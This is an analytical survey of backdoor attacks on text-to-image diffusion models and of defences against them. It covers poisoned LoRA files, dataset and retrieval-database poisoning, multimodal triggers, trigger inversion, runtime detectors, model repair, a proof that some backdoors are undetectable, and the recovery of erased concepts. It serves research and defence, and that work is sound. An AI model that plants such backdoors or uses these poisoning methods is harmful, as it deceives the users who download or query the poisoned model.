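Textual Inversion and DreamBooth adapt a generator to draw a particular person, pet or style from a few pictures. Textual Inversion learns one new token and leaves the rest of the model fixed, while DreamBooth fine-tunes the model itself. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) turned both methods into backdoor attacks in which the new token triggers the model to draw an object the attacker chose. Dai and colleagues point out that such attacks depend on how a given model is built, and that the target has to be a class of object, such as a dog or a car.

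Users also share the results of fine-tuning as small files. The usual format, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), stores an update to each weight matrix as the product of two much smaller matrices. A user downloads the file and adds it to a model they already have.

*When LoRA Betrays* (2026) presents MasqLoRA, a LoRA file that provides the advertised subject or style and also contains a backdoor. The attacker needs a small set of ordinary captioned pictures for the advertised function and a few for the backdoor. Sharing sites such as Civitai generally don't check LoRA files for backdoors, so an attacker can reach many users with one upload.

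*LoRango* (2026) splits the attack between two files. Each works as advertised, both alone and with unrelated files, but if a user loads the two together, the generator's output moves towards the attacker's target. The second file acts as the trigger, so the prompt can be ordinary. A sharing site that tests each file separately would find nothing, and testing combinations takes much more work, since 1,000 files form 499,500 pairs. However, the attacker has to get both files onto the same computer, which is harder than distributing one.

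### How the attacks compare

Chen and colleagues compared SemBD with six earlier attacks. The table gives their results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The CLIP score, FID and LPIPS are all for clean prompts. LPIPS measures how different the pictures look from those of the original model, with 0 meaning no difference. IBA attacks the text encoder and uses sentence structure as its trigger.

| Attack | Attack success rate | LPIPS | CLIP score | FID |
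|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | – | 0.00 | 26.44 | 24.49 |
| VillanDiffusion | 90.8% | 0.67 | 26.45 | 24.48 |
| Personalisation | 74.5% | 0.47 | 25.15 | 24.43 |
| Rickrolling | 97.6% | 0.18 | 26.92 | 24.81 |
| EvilEdit | 100% | 0.19 | 26.82 | 24.21 |
| BadT2I | 53.6% | 0.23 | 27.09 | 24.43 |
| IBA | 66.2% | 0.55 | 15.85 | 48.70 |
| SemBD | 100% | 0.33 | 25.32 | 23.83 |

The team that developed one of the attacks ran this comparison, and attacks with different targets may not be equally hard to carry out, so the ranking is only a rough guide. Still, the results suggest that editing a few matrices can work at least as well as fine-tuning a whole denoiser.

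Only IBA would stand out to a user who checked the CLIP score and FID. VillanDiffusion nearly matched the clean model on both, but its LPIPS of 0.67 was the highest in the table, so its images for ordinary prompts had changed considerably. A user would need the original model to notice this change, and would then have less reason to use the backdoored copy.

### Damage without the trigger

Rickrolling looks nearly harmless on clean prompts in that table. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, found damage that doesn't show up in such averages. They backdoored the text encoder to add a black-and-white style when the trigger is present. When they asked for "a black and white photo of a cat" without the trigger, the model sometimes produced a colour picture.

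The diagnostic method SEMAD compares the clean and backdoored encoders on 120 prompts related to the attacker's target and 120 unrelated ones. A prompt's drift score is one minus the cosine similarity between its two encodings. When the target was a black-and-white style, related prompts drifted on average 9.4 times as far as unrelated ones. The ratio was 3.2 when the target was a blurry style and 1.5 when it was a dog.

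Chen and Zhu also generated images with both models and used an unmodified CLIP model to measure how well the images matched the prompts. With the black-and-white backdoor, the match score fell by as much as 0.10, about a third, on related prompts but hardly changed on unrelated ones. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p < 0.001). General test sets contain few prompts about black-and-white photographs, so a large drop on those prompts barely changes the average score.

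In their explanation, the backdoor loss pulls triggered prompts towards the target's encoding, while the utility loss holds clean prompts in place. The target's own encoding moves little, but nearby encodings drift to make room. They found that the drift around style targets changes quickly between similar prompts and follows a few main directions.

The evidence for objects is much weaker. With a dog as the target, related and unrelated prompts did not differ significantly (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu argue that some related prompts were still badly affected. At the worst 5%, the match fell by 0.0261 for related prompts and 0.0229 for unrelated ones, but at the worst 1% it fell slightly less for related prompts (0.0415 against 0.0423). That looks more like noise than hidden damage. Textual Inversion, which changes only one token, also had little effect on other prompts.

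Chen and Zhu argue that repairs aimed at the trigger leave this damage in place. Making the trigger meaningless changes the encoding of prompts that contain it, but the drift affects prompts that don't. They infer this from the design of such repairs and don't test it directly. They propose realigning the encoder with a clean one, but a defender who has a clean encoder could often just use that, unless the poisoned one has useful extra training.

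### Poisoning only the training data

In the attacks described so far, the attacker controls the training or the weights. An attacker who can only add files to a dataset has less control, but may affect a model that a careful developer trains.

In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2024) patched and mislabelled some training pictures, as in BadNets, and left the diffusion training unchanged. When asked for the attacker's chosen class, the resulting models sometimes drew the wrong object. The patch also appeared in a larger share of the generated pictures than of the training pictures, an effect they call trigger amplification.

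They found that defenders can use both results. Because the generator makes the patch more common, poisoned data is easier to detect in the generated pictures than in the original dataset. They also reported that, at low poison rates, a classifier trained on generated pictures was less vulnerable to the backdoor than one trained on the poisoned originals. In TEMPO-Diffusion, by contrast, generated pictures carried a backdoor into a classifier, but the attacker had trained the generator to do that.

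Dai and colleagues reduced the amount of poisoned data needed. They hid the trigger in natural phrases, such as a sentence that mentions a cat, and made small changes to the target pictures so that CLIP places them closer to the poisoned prompt. This helps the attack override the strong link a generator has already learned between "cat" and pictures of cats. With 10 poisoned samples, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on several models. The count of 10 is hard to interpret without knowing how much clean data surrounds the samples and how often training repeats them. The result is weak evidence about a model trained from scratch on billions of pictures.

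Most of these attacks pair a poisoned picture with a caption that doesn't match it, so a person or program that compares the two can reject the sample. *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a CVPR 2026 paper, describes a clean-label attack, in which every caption still matches its picture. The attacker adds nearly invisible noise to the picture and rewrites the caption with synonyms and a different sentence structure, which together form the trigger. The paper reports high attack success and little loss of normal quality, and the poisoned samples passed commercial content filters. Nightshade, a tool that lets artists poison models trained on their work, also works only through the training data.

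### Poisoning a retrieval database

Some generators search a database for pictures related to the prompt and use them as extra input. This lets a smaller model produce good results but also gives an attacker another target.

In *Retrievals Can Be Detrimental*, Fang, Sui and colleagues (2026) present BadRDM, an attack on diffusion models that retrieve pictures from a database to guide generation. They add a small number of harmful pictures to the database, then retrain the retriever, the model that matches prompts to pictures, so that a trigger in the prompt retrieves these pictures. Retrievers are usually trained to pull matching texts and pictures together and push others apart, and BadRDM uses the same training to link the trigger to the attacker's pictures. Fang and colleagues report strong attacks on two common tasks with little effect on normal use, even against common defences.

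The attacker needs write access to the database and control over the retriever, which are demanding requirements. But the attack does not modify the diffusion model, so inspecting the model's weights would not reveal it.

### Triggers in both text and image

Image editors take a picture and an instruction, so an attacker could hide a trigger in each. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, found that when both triggers were used, almost all of the attack's effect came from the one in the text.

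They fine-tuned InstructPix2Pix, an editor built on Stable Diffusion, and scored each output by its similarity to the attacker's target minus its similarity to the clean result. Let v(∅) be the score without triggers, v(I) and v(T) the scores with only the image or only the text trigger, and v(I,T) the score with both. They measured the contribution of the text trigger with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit:

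φ_T = ½ [ v(T) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v(I,T) − v(I) ]

This is the average of the gains from adding the text trigger to a clean input and to one that already has the image trigger. The formula for the image trigger is the same with the roles exchanged. The interaction between the two is v(I,T) − v(I) − v(T) + v(∅), which is positive if their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects.

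In one setting, where the image trigger was a white box, the text trigger contributed 0.974 and the image trigger 0.006, with an interaction of −0.009. These figures imply that the text trigger alone raised the score by 0.979, the image trigger alone by 0.010, and both together by 0.980. The text trigger dominated in all 18 combinations of triggers, poison rates and poisoning methods.

An image trigger can work in this editor. When Wang and colleagues poisoned the training data with image triggers alone, the attack succeeded 61% to 78% of the time, compared with 99.6% for text triggers alone. The image trigger failed only when the training data also contained the text trigger.

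This is unsurprising when every poisoned example contains both triggers, since the model can then reduce its loss by learning the easier one. It is more surprising in Wang and colleagues' other design, where a third of the poisoned examples had only an image trigger. They suggest that the text produces stronger and more consistent gradients and that the model discards fine details of the image, but they did not test either explanation.

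The text trigger dominated less when the image trigger was eyeglasses. At a 10% poison rate in the mixed design, the reported figures imply that the image trigger alone raised the score by 0.213, and that adding it to the text trigger raised the score from 0.820 to 0.887. These experiments all used one editor and one dataset of faces, and the clean task was to return the input picture unchanged. Editors trained on real instructions might behave differently.

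### Models that generate both text and images

Unified autoregressive models use one network to represent text and pictures as tokens and generate them one at a time, each depending on those before it. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) showed in *Token by Token, Compromised* that a backdoor in such a model can spread from a picture to the text that follows it.

The ToBAC attack uses two kinds of poisoned pairs. The first matches a prompt containing an ordinary trigger word with a picture that contains a logo or symbol. The second matches the same picture with text that promotes the attacker's message. After training, the model draws the symbol when a prompt contains the trigger word. This picture then becomes part of the model's context and leads it to produce the message.

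In the data-only version, Braun and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, LIQUID and Janus-Pro, on 10,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned. They counted an attack as successful only if both the picture and the text carried the attacker's content. Janus-Pro's success rates were 90.3% for a rainbow flag, 78.8% for an anarchy symbol and 20.3% for an invented pear logo. LIQUID's were 48.4%, 57.2% and 28.3%. In a second version, the attacker controls training and teaches the model to imitate a clean copy's response to the target prompt, as in BadT2I. This version succeeded in 55% of attempts with LIQUID. Without the trigger, neither version produced the attacker's content in both the picture and the text.

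The attack worked better when the picture linked the trigger word to the message. When Braun and colleagues connected the two directly, the success rate with the rainbow flag fell from 90.3% to 22.7% on Janus-Pro and from 48.4% to 14.8% on LIQUID. They think the many image tokens between the trigger and the text weaken the connection.

Braun and colleagues based a defence on that dependence. Developers of unified models train them to produce pictures from text and text from pictures, often with separate data for each. Braun and colleagues instead used every text-picture pair in both directions with equal probability. A poisoned picture then has two competing texts, the attacker's message and the prompt with the trigger word, so the model no longer learns a reliable path from one to the other. On LIQUID, the attack's success rate fell from 48.4% to 0% for the flag, from 57.2% to 2.4% for the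 anarchy symbol and from 28.3% to 7.8% for the pear logo. Picture quality got slightly worse, with the FID rising by 0.9 to 1.5 points.

The defence applies only when the developer controls training and the attacker controls some of the data, so it doesn't protect someone who downloads a model that is already poisoned. It breaks the link between picture and text, so the trigger word may still produce the symbol. Braun and colleagues tested it against the original attack, but an attacker who expects training in both directions could design the poisoned pairs differently.

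## Finding and removing backdoors

Someone who downloads a generator rarely has a list of triggers to try, so defences look for side effects that many triggers share. The side effects a defender can see depend on their access to the model. Someone with the weights can search them for a hidden trigger and retrain the model. The operator of a running service can check each input as it arrives, usually by recording the network's internal activity during generation. A customer of someone else's service sees only the pictures. Developers who control training can step in earlier, as Braun and colleagues did for models that generate both text and images.

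### Recovering the trigger from the weights

A defender who suspects a trigger in the starting noise can try to reconstruct it, which researchers call trigger inversion. Elijah, a 2024 defence whose authors include all three creators of BadDiffusion, exploits the correction that such an attack has to build into the network. At step 1,000, that correction is about half of the trigger image r, and it remains when the defender averages the network's predictions over many draws of noise. The defender therefore searches for a pattern τ that satisfies

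average of ε_θ(ε + τ, 1000) ≈ 0.5 · τ

The input at this step is almost pure noise, so an ideal clean network would return nearly all of it, and the factor would be close to 1. The defender then generates pictures from noise that contains the recovered pattern. If the pictures are nearly identical, the model probably has a backdoor. To remove it, the defender retrains the network until it makes the same predictions for noise with the pattern as for noise without it.

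TERD, also from 2024, describes several noise attacks with one formula and refines the recovered trigger by running several sampling steps. With the trigger in hand, the defender can also test individual inputs. Suppose ordinary noise has mean zero and triggered noise has mean r, with the same spread. The trigger is then the likelier explanation of an input x whenever

x · r > ‖r‖²/2

This test's false positive and false negative rates are both Φ(−‖r‖/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a trigger like BadDiffusion's grey box, ‖r‖ is about 12, and the test errs on about one input in a billion. TooBad limits the size of its triggers, which keeps ‖r‖ to at most about 3.7 on CIFAR-10 images, so the test would be wrong at least 3% of the time even if the defender had recovered the trigger perfectly.

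Both methods look for one fixed pattern in the noise. A prompt backdoor does not change the noise, and its trigger can be any word, phrase or meaning, so there is no such pattern to recover. These defences therefore work best against the attacks that are hardest to carry out, because attackers seldom control a victim's starting noise.

### Judging by the pictures alone

UFID, a defence from 2025, checks whether a model keeps producing the same picture when its input changes slightly. It makes several slightly altered copies of an input, generates a picture from each, and averages the similarity over all pairs of pictures. It treats a high average as a sign of a backdoor. The method needs no access to the model's internals and works for triggers in the noise or the prompt.

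This detection method works well when the attacker's target is a single fixed image. In *BlackMirror*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested it on a text-to-image model they had backdoored with VillanDiffusion, and it found 83% of the triggered prompts with no false alarms. On seven other attacks, it raised false alarms on 38% to 68% of clean prompts. Those attacks replace one object, add a patch or impose a style, while the rest of the picture varies as much as usual.

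Li and colleagues also tried using CLIP to score how well each picture matched its prompt. This missed 28% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 42.5% of clean ones. Replacing a dog with a cat hardly changes the overall match if the park, umbrella and weather are correct.

The detector BlackMirror compares the prompt and the picture object by object. For example, if a trigger makes a backdoored model turn dogs into cats, a prompt that contains the trigger and asks for a dog with an umbrella would produce a cat with an umbrella.

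1. A language model lists the objects in the prompt: dog and umbrella.
2. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, lists the objects in the generated image. It does this several times, and BlackMirror keeps the objects that appear in at least half of the lists. Here they are a cat, an umbrella and a tree.
3. BlackMirror compares the two lists. The umbrella is in both, so it counts as safe. The cat and the tree are new, and the dog is missing, so all three are suspicious.
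4. BlackMirror randomly removes safe objects from the prompt and leaves the rest, including any trigger, in place. The suspect model generates five new pictures from these shortened prompts.
5. For each picture and each suspicious object, the vision-language model answers whether the object is present. BlackMirror turns its scores for "yes" and "no" into a probability between 0 and 1. For a missing object, it uses the probability of absence.
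6. BlackMirror averages the five probabilities for each object, takes the highest average and raises an alarm if it exceeds 0.999.

The tree will probably be absent from some of the new pictures, while the cat keeps appearing. The 0.999 threshold is strict, because a single picture in which the model puts the cat's presence at 99% lowers the average over the five pictures to at most 0.998, which is enough to prevent an alarm.

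Li and colleagues ran this procedure on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 200 prompts per pair of original and target, half of them with triggers. Averaged over eight attacks, BlackMirror found 95% of triggered prompts and raised false alarms on 15% of clean ones. Without the second round of pictures, the false alarm rate was 93%, because generators often add things the prompt doesn't mention. The paper's text gives a false alarm rate below 5% for object replacement, but its results show 14% for BadT2I and 10% for EvilEdit. The rate was 28% for VillanDiffusion, whose target is a fixed image, compared with zero for UFID.

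A false alarm rate of 15% is high for a public service. If one prompt in 1,000 contained a trigger, 100,000 prompts would produce about 95 correct alarms and 15,000 false ones. Each check also requires five extra images. BlackMirror is more practical for auditing a suspicious model with a few hundred prompts, because a person can check each alarm. It also identifies which object was wrong, which a similarity score cannot do.

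### Inspecting the network while it generates

A defender who can run the model on their own computer can inspect its cross-attention maps as well as its images. T2IShield (2024) uses the maps of the prompt's words to detect backdoors. Maps for different words, such as "dog" and "umbrella", normally differ, but in early backdoor attacks the trigger's pattern spreads to the other words' maps until they look alike. One version of the detector, FTT, measures the overall size of the differences between the maps and flags the prompt if the total is too small. The other, CDA, detects finer changes by comparing the correlations between maps. T2IShield can also identify the trigger token and edit the model to remove its effect.

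*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li et al., 2026) compared six existing detectors and variants on five attacks using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, scaled from 0 to 100 so that 50 is chance. Both versions of T2IShield, FTT and CDA, scored 99.9 on Rickrolling. On IBA, whose sentence-structure trigger is meant to leave few traces inside the network, FTT scored 40.9 and CDA 5.5.

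A score of 5.5 means the detector ranked almost every triggered prompt as less suspicious than a clean one. A defender could reverse the rule only if they already knew which attack they faced.

*Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (Zhai, ICCV 2025) introduces NaviT2I, which masks a prompt's tokens one at a time and measures how much the network's neuron activations change at the start of denoising. It adjusts for how much each token matters to the prompt's meaning, and flags the prompt as suspicious if a token has an unusually large effect. The check takes about 7 runs of the denoiser, compared with 50 for T2IShield and 200 for UFID.

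NaviT2I works when the trigger acts early. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured its accuracy at 91% when BadT2I's trigger was a single token and 75% when it was a sentence. Against a backdoor planted with DreamBooth, accuracy was 53%, hardly better than guessing. They found that this backdoor mostly disturbs the middle and later steps, which NaviT2I doesn't examine.

#### Changing the attention on purpose

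The detector in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, called SET, interferes with the network instead of only observing it. It multiplies the attention scores by a factor λ before the softmax:

R_λ = softmax(λ · QKᵀ/√d) · V

A small factor λ spreads attention evenly over the words, and a large one concentrates it on the highest-scoring word. SET uses factors of 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20 during the first five denoising steps and measures how far the response R_λ moves from the normal response. A small network turns each prompt's measurements into a point. SET learns a sphere that contains most of the points from 1,000 clean prompts, and it flags any prompt whose point falls outside the sphere.

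Li and colleagues support this with a theorem. Near λ = 1, the average squared shift is Γ · (λ − 1)², where Γ is a constant for each type of prompt. If Γ differs between clean and triggered prompts, their average squared shifts also differ. Li and colleagues assume that Γ differs but do not prove it, and the theorem applies only close to λ = 1, far from the factors that SET uses. It also does not establish whether triggered prompts shift more or less than clean ones.

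SET had an average AUROC of 95.1 across the five attacks and 92.9 on IBA, but its accuracy on IBA was only 64.9%. Its scores ranked triggered and clean prompts nearly correctly, but the learned sphere separated them poorly. SET also seems sensitive to its settings. Its AUROC fell to 37.8 with 600 clean prompts instead of 1,000, and to 44.5 with 1,200. With three denoising steps instead of five it was 42.0, and with seven it was 68.3. SET may therefore do worse on attacks that weren't used to choose its settings.

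#### Jumps between denoising steps

*Backdoor Sentinel* describes an auditor who cannot see a company's weights but receives a log of the noise predictions made during generation. Its detector compares each prediction with the next:

TNC_t = mean squared difference between ε̂_t and ε̂_{t−1}

Clean prompts usually produce smooth sequences, but a triggered prompt produces a jump when the backdoor diverts image generation from its normal course. The auditor calculates the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of TNC_t at each step from 500 clean prompts. The detector raises an alarm if TNC_t exceeds μ_t + k_t · σ_t at any step it checks.

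The multiplier k_t varies from 2.5, at steps where clean prompts differ most, to 6, where they differ least. A fixed limit of three standard deviations would cause too many false alarms because the detector checks about 30 steps. Even if the measurements were independent and normally distributed, about 4% of clean prompts would exceed it at one or more steps.

Wang and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 86% over five attacks, with 96% against VillanDiffusion but about 75% against EvilEdit and the DreamBooth backdoor. They also trained models with a penalty on the jumps, which made detection less accurate but made the pictures much worse, with or without the trigger. Accuracy also dropped sharply when the clean baseline and the test used different guidance settings, which control how closely the picture follows the prompt, so the auditor needs a separate baseline for each setting.

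#### Learning what normal generation looks like

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a predictor on clean prompts only, whereas the detectors above each look for a particular abnormality. At each step, the method, NDDL, summarises the attention, the latent and the predicted noise in a short list of numbers r_t, from which the predictor estimates r_{t+1}. A prompt's suspicion score is its highest average prediction error over any window of five steps. The threshold is the mean score of clean prompts plus a multiple of the standard deviation of those scores.

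Suppose the predictor's error on a normal step is at most η, and the backdoor changes the step by δ. The error is then at most η for a clean prompt and at least ‖δ‖ − η for a triggered one, so this method is certain to separate them if ‖δ‖ > 2η. This assumes the predictor is equally accurate in states that only a backdoor produces, which are absent from its training data.

NDDL was 96.8% to 99% accurate on five attacks, including MasqLoRA, against Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 91.2% accurate on Rickrolling against Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion transformer. Combining signals matters most, as accuracy was 59% to 64% with attention, latent or noise alone. Because the predictor learns only from clean prompts, NDDL should transfer to new attacks better than the other methods. The main experiments did not include an attacker who trained a model to evade it.

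### Repairing a model that responds to prompts

Once a detector has found one triggered prompt, the owner can try to remove the backdoor. The obvious method is to apply concept erasure to the trigger, but this can damage the model further. For instance, EvilEdit can make a model generate a zebra when prompted with "beautiful dog". Erasing that phrase stops it from producing zebras, but the model still doesn't generate a dog for it.

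Wang and colleagues therefore used a second image model as a guide. A language model expands the suspicious prompt into 100 versions by adding details around the original words, which keeps the trigger in without anyone having to identify it. The second model and the suspect model each generate a picture from every version. The owner fine-tunes the suspect model with two losses, one that trains it to denoise the second model's pictures correctly despite the trigger, and another that pushes its predictions on those pictures away from its predictions on the backdoored pictures. Training covers only the part of the denoising process where the detector found jumps, and takes about three minutes on one graphics card.

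They compared this method, TNC-Detox, with two editing methods on four backdoored copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4. FID here compares pictures generated from clean prompts with those from a clean model.

| Model | Attack success rate | FID on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 84.9% | 42.9 |
| Edited with REFACT | 48.5% | 43.0 |
| Edited with UCE | 23.2% | 90.2 |
| Repaired with TNC-Detox | 1.5% | 42.4 |

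The guide in these tests was a clean Stable Diffusion 1.4. An owner who has a clean version of their own model can use it instead of repairing the backdoored one. The repair is more useful when the backdoored model has valuable extra training or is newer than the guide. It also starts from a single triggered prompt, so a second backdoor with a different trigger and target may well survive.

### Why the scores disagree

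Published results for backdoor detection vary widely. *STEDiff* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports detection rates of up to 99.8% for its defence, STEDF, which looks for unusual concentrations in the weights and uneven behaviour across time steps. T2IShield's FTT version scored between 8% and 15% on prompts that triggered Hydra, the attack introduced in *Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

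Those two figures use different measures. The second is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of triggered prompts found):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If half of the prompts contain triggers, a detector that flags every prompt gets an F1 of 67%. An F1 of 8% on such a test is a real failure, because the detector found only 4% to 9% of the triggered prompts, depending on how many false alarms it raised. The 99.8% is STEDF's best result, not its average.

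The type of trigger explains much of the gap. T2IShield was built for triggers that dominate the whole prompt. In a Hydra attack, eight attackers in turn plant backdoors in the same model, and each backdoor redirects one concept to another, such as sunglasses to a sandwich. The attackers choose trigger words that are rare, have encodings already close to the target concept, and disturb other concepts as little as possible. The other words in the prompt still have their normal effect, so their attention maps show little sign of the backdoor.

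Detection scores also varied with the source of the prompts. FTT's F1 was 8.2% on prompts from LAION, 9.3% on COCO and 15.5% on ImageNet. DAA-I, a later detector that follows attention over time, scored 30.8%, 31.5% and 66.2%. Wang and colleagues ran all the detectors with their default settings. A threshold chosen for one model can be wrong for another, which can lower F1 but doesn't affect AUROC. The Hydra results therefore don't show whether a recalibrated T2IShield would have done better.

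The third factor is whether the attacker adapted to the detector. Hydra's triggers are designed to keep hundreds of backdoors from interfering with each other, and its training objective does not target any detector. An attacker who did target one might evade detection even better. In tests by Li and colleagues, STEDF's accuracy was between 96% and 99% on four attacks but 89% on STEBA, the attack that Pan and colleagues published alongside STEDF.

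The same detector can get very different results against the same attack in different papers. The table shows AUROC scores from three of the 2026 papers.

| Detector and attack | Li and colleagues, SET paper | Wang and colleagues, Backdoor Sentinel paper | Li and colleagues, NDDL paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield on BadT2I | 99.8 | 51.4 | 84.6 |
| T2IShield on EvilEdit | 45.0 | 50.1 | 85.8 |
| NaviT2I on BadT2I | 99.9 | 95.4 | 96.9 |
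| NaviT2I on EvilEdit | 70.8 | 74.8 | 95.5 |
| UFID on BadT2I | 28.7 | 45.2 | 71.4 |
| UFID on EvilEdit | 49.0 | 49.5 | 62.2 |

The tests in the first two columns used Stable Diffusion 1.4, COCO captions and the CDA version of T2IShield. Those in the third used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and prompts written by real users. This may explain some of the difference between the third column and the others, but not why T2IShield was almost perfect on BadT2I in the first column and no better than chance in the second. BadT2I can add a patch, replace an object or change a style, and these leave different traces, so an attack's name alone doesn't specify what was tested.

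Results on newer architectures add to the uncertainty. Zhai reported that NaviT2I works on diffusion transformers as well as U-Nets. Wang and colleagues measured its accuracy at 51% on Stable Diffusion 3 backdoored with BadT2I, while Li and colleagues measured 84% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 backdoored with Rickrolling.

Each of the three teams in the table ranked its own detector first on average. NaviT2I's good results on BadT2I are more convincing than those rankings because three teams with rival methods obtained them. The same comparison suggests that EvilEdit is still hard to detect reliably.

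### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in a classifier that no efficient algorithm can find. The paper gives two constructions with different guarantees.

The first works for any classifier and uses a digital signature scheme, in which the holder of a secret key can sign a message and anyone can check the signature. The trainer adds a check that reads part of the input as a message and its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier returns the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. The signature can sit in the least significant digits of the input, where it barely changes how the input looks. An inspector who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to find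 even one input on which the two classifiers differ. The proof therefore assumes that forging signatures is infeasible, a standard assumption in cryptography. It gives no guarantee against an inspector who can read the model's internals and find the check.

The second construction works even if the inspector has all the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple models. One is a network with random Fourier features, where the first layer is random and stays fixed while training fits only the last layer. The dishonest trainer draws the first layer from a distribution that looks like ordinary Gaussian noise but has a secret direction. Moving an input slightly in that direction flips the sign of every feature, which flips the classifier's answer. Telling the two distributions apart would mean solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard, related to lattices (regular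 grids of points in many dimensions).

The second proof doesn't cover diffusion models, because their developers train every layer, leaving no fixed random layer to tamper with. The first proof doesn't depend on the output being a label, so a similar check could probably be placed in front of a generator that people use only through a company's interface. The starting noise is large enough to hold a signature, but in a short prompt the signature would look like a string of random characters. People who download the weights could look for the added check.

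The proofs also concern an inspector who has no triggered input. But the operator of an image service can see both the prompt that contains the trigger and the image it produces. Most detectors in this literature rely on observing the backdoor in use.

Conversely, the low scores on Hydra and IBA show only that particular tests missed those backdoors, not that they are undetectable in the sense of the proof, and SET did rank IBA's prompts fairly well. The theorem does rule out a general procedure that could search any model and certify it free of backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested a defence that avoids the search. It runs the classifier on many randomly perturbed copies of each input and combines the answers, which can cancel an undiscovered backdoor if the random changes are larger than the one the trigger needs.

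## Adversarial prompts and tests of concept removal

Even if nobody has tampered with an image generator, an attacker who controls only the prompt may be able to degrade its output or make it produce an image that the developers tried to prevent. Most research concerns the second goal, because it also tests whether developers can remove a concept from a trained model.

### Prompts that spoil the result

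T2VAttack, a study of text-to-video models, pursues the first goal. Its creators replaced words in a prompt with synonyms or inserted extra words, and they tested models such as CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo. In general form, the attacker looks for a prompt p′ close to the original prompt p that minimises

S( G(p′), p )

where G(p′) is the generated video and S measures how well it matches the original prompt. A second objective targets the video's motion instead. T2VAttack's creators found that changing a single word could do considerable damage.

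A synonym rarely means exactly the same thing, and an inserted word may rightly change the video. A lower score matters only if the drop exceeds the normal variation between videos generated from different starting noise. People who write their own prompts have little reason to ruin their own videos, so the attack mainly tests reliability unless other software rewrites the prompt before the model receives it.

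Other researchers study prompts that get past the safety filters around a generator, which block requests or finished pictures without changing the model itself.

### How concept erasure works

Developers use concept erasure to remove an object, style, person or type of content from the model itself, because retraining a large model on cleaner data takes far more computation. Nudity is the usual test case.

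Some methods remove a concept by editing the cross-attention weights. UCE (Unified Concept Editing) recalculates W_k and W_v so that the unwanted word produces the keys and values of a harmless substitute. A UCE edit takes about two seconds, according to *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026). EvilEdit uses the same kind of algebra to plant backdoors.

Other methods retrain the denoiser. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion, 2023) keeps a frozen copy of the original network, ε\*, and trains the new one so that, when the prompt is the concept c, it predicts

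ε\*(x_t, t) − η · [ ε\*(x_t, c, t) − ε\*(x_t, t) ]

Here ε\*(x_t, t) is the original model's prediction without a prompt, so the bracket is what the word c adds to the prediction. ESD subtracts this, scaled by η, so that the word steers the image away from the concept. Training needs no photographs of the concept because the frozen model supplies the targets.

Retraining many weights can damage unrelated abilities, so some methods change only the weights that matter most for the concept being removed. SalUn picks these weights at the start, based on the size of their gradients. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) found that which weights matter most changes at every training step. Their method, TRuST, picks the weights again at each step, and in the best case it needed 22 times fewer steps than earlier methods.

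The text encoder is a third place to intervene. Struppek and colleagues changed it to remap words linked to nudity or violence. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and steer each generation away from the concept. SAFREE does this to the encoded prompt, which makes generation take about 1.5 times as long. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can switch such steering off.

### Why a concept can survive

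UCE and ESD change what the model generates when a prompt names the concept. The denoiser learned the concept's shapes and textures from images, and it may still be able to generate them in response to something else in the input.

Farashah and colleagues found one such route in the text encoder. They trained it to encode prompts containing an unwanted concept as it would encode harmless prompts. One version changed the encoding of only the words that express the concept, while the other changed the encoding of every word. Published attack prompts brought nudity back in 11.8% of attempts against the first version and 1.1% against the second.

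They attribute this to the text encoder, which mixes information between words. In the encoding of "a red car on a bridge", the vectors for "car" and "bridge" also carry some information about "red". In CLIP's encoder, this information reaches only later words, while in T5 it reaches all of them. An edit to "red" alone therefore leaves information about the colour in other words' vectors, and the denoiser can still use it.

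Erased concepts can also be recovered through the starting noise. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) report that *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025) ran the diffusion process in reverse to find noise from which erased models still produced the concept. This noise was about as probable as ordinary random noise. They also cite an analysis that distinguishes erasure methods that disrupt the model's guidance towards a concept from those that make the concept itself less likely.

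Some unwanted content combines concepts that are harmless on their own, such as Mansi and colleagues' example of a child drinking beer. Erasing either concept would ruin many harmless images, so an editing method has to remove the combination while keeping both concepts, which few methods attempt.

### What the tester can see

The simplest test runs a fixed set of prompts through the model after a concept has been removed. One such set, I2P, contains 4,703 prompts that real users wrote. When Farashah and colleagues' own method, TEA (Text Encoder Alignment), was tested on these prompts, a detector found 8 exposed body parts in the generated images, more than 99% fewer than with the original model. Anyone can easily repeat a fixed test, but a developer can also tune a method until it passes.

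The black-box tool Ring-A-Bell builds prompts from a text encoder's representation of the concept. Researchers often reuse prompts that such a tool produced earlier, for example against another model. The benchmark is then another fixed set of prompts, chosen without searching for weaknesses in the erased model under test.

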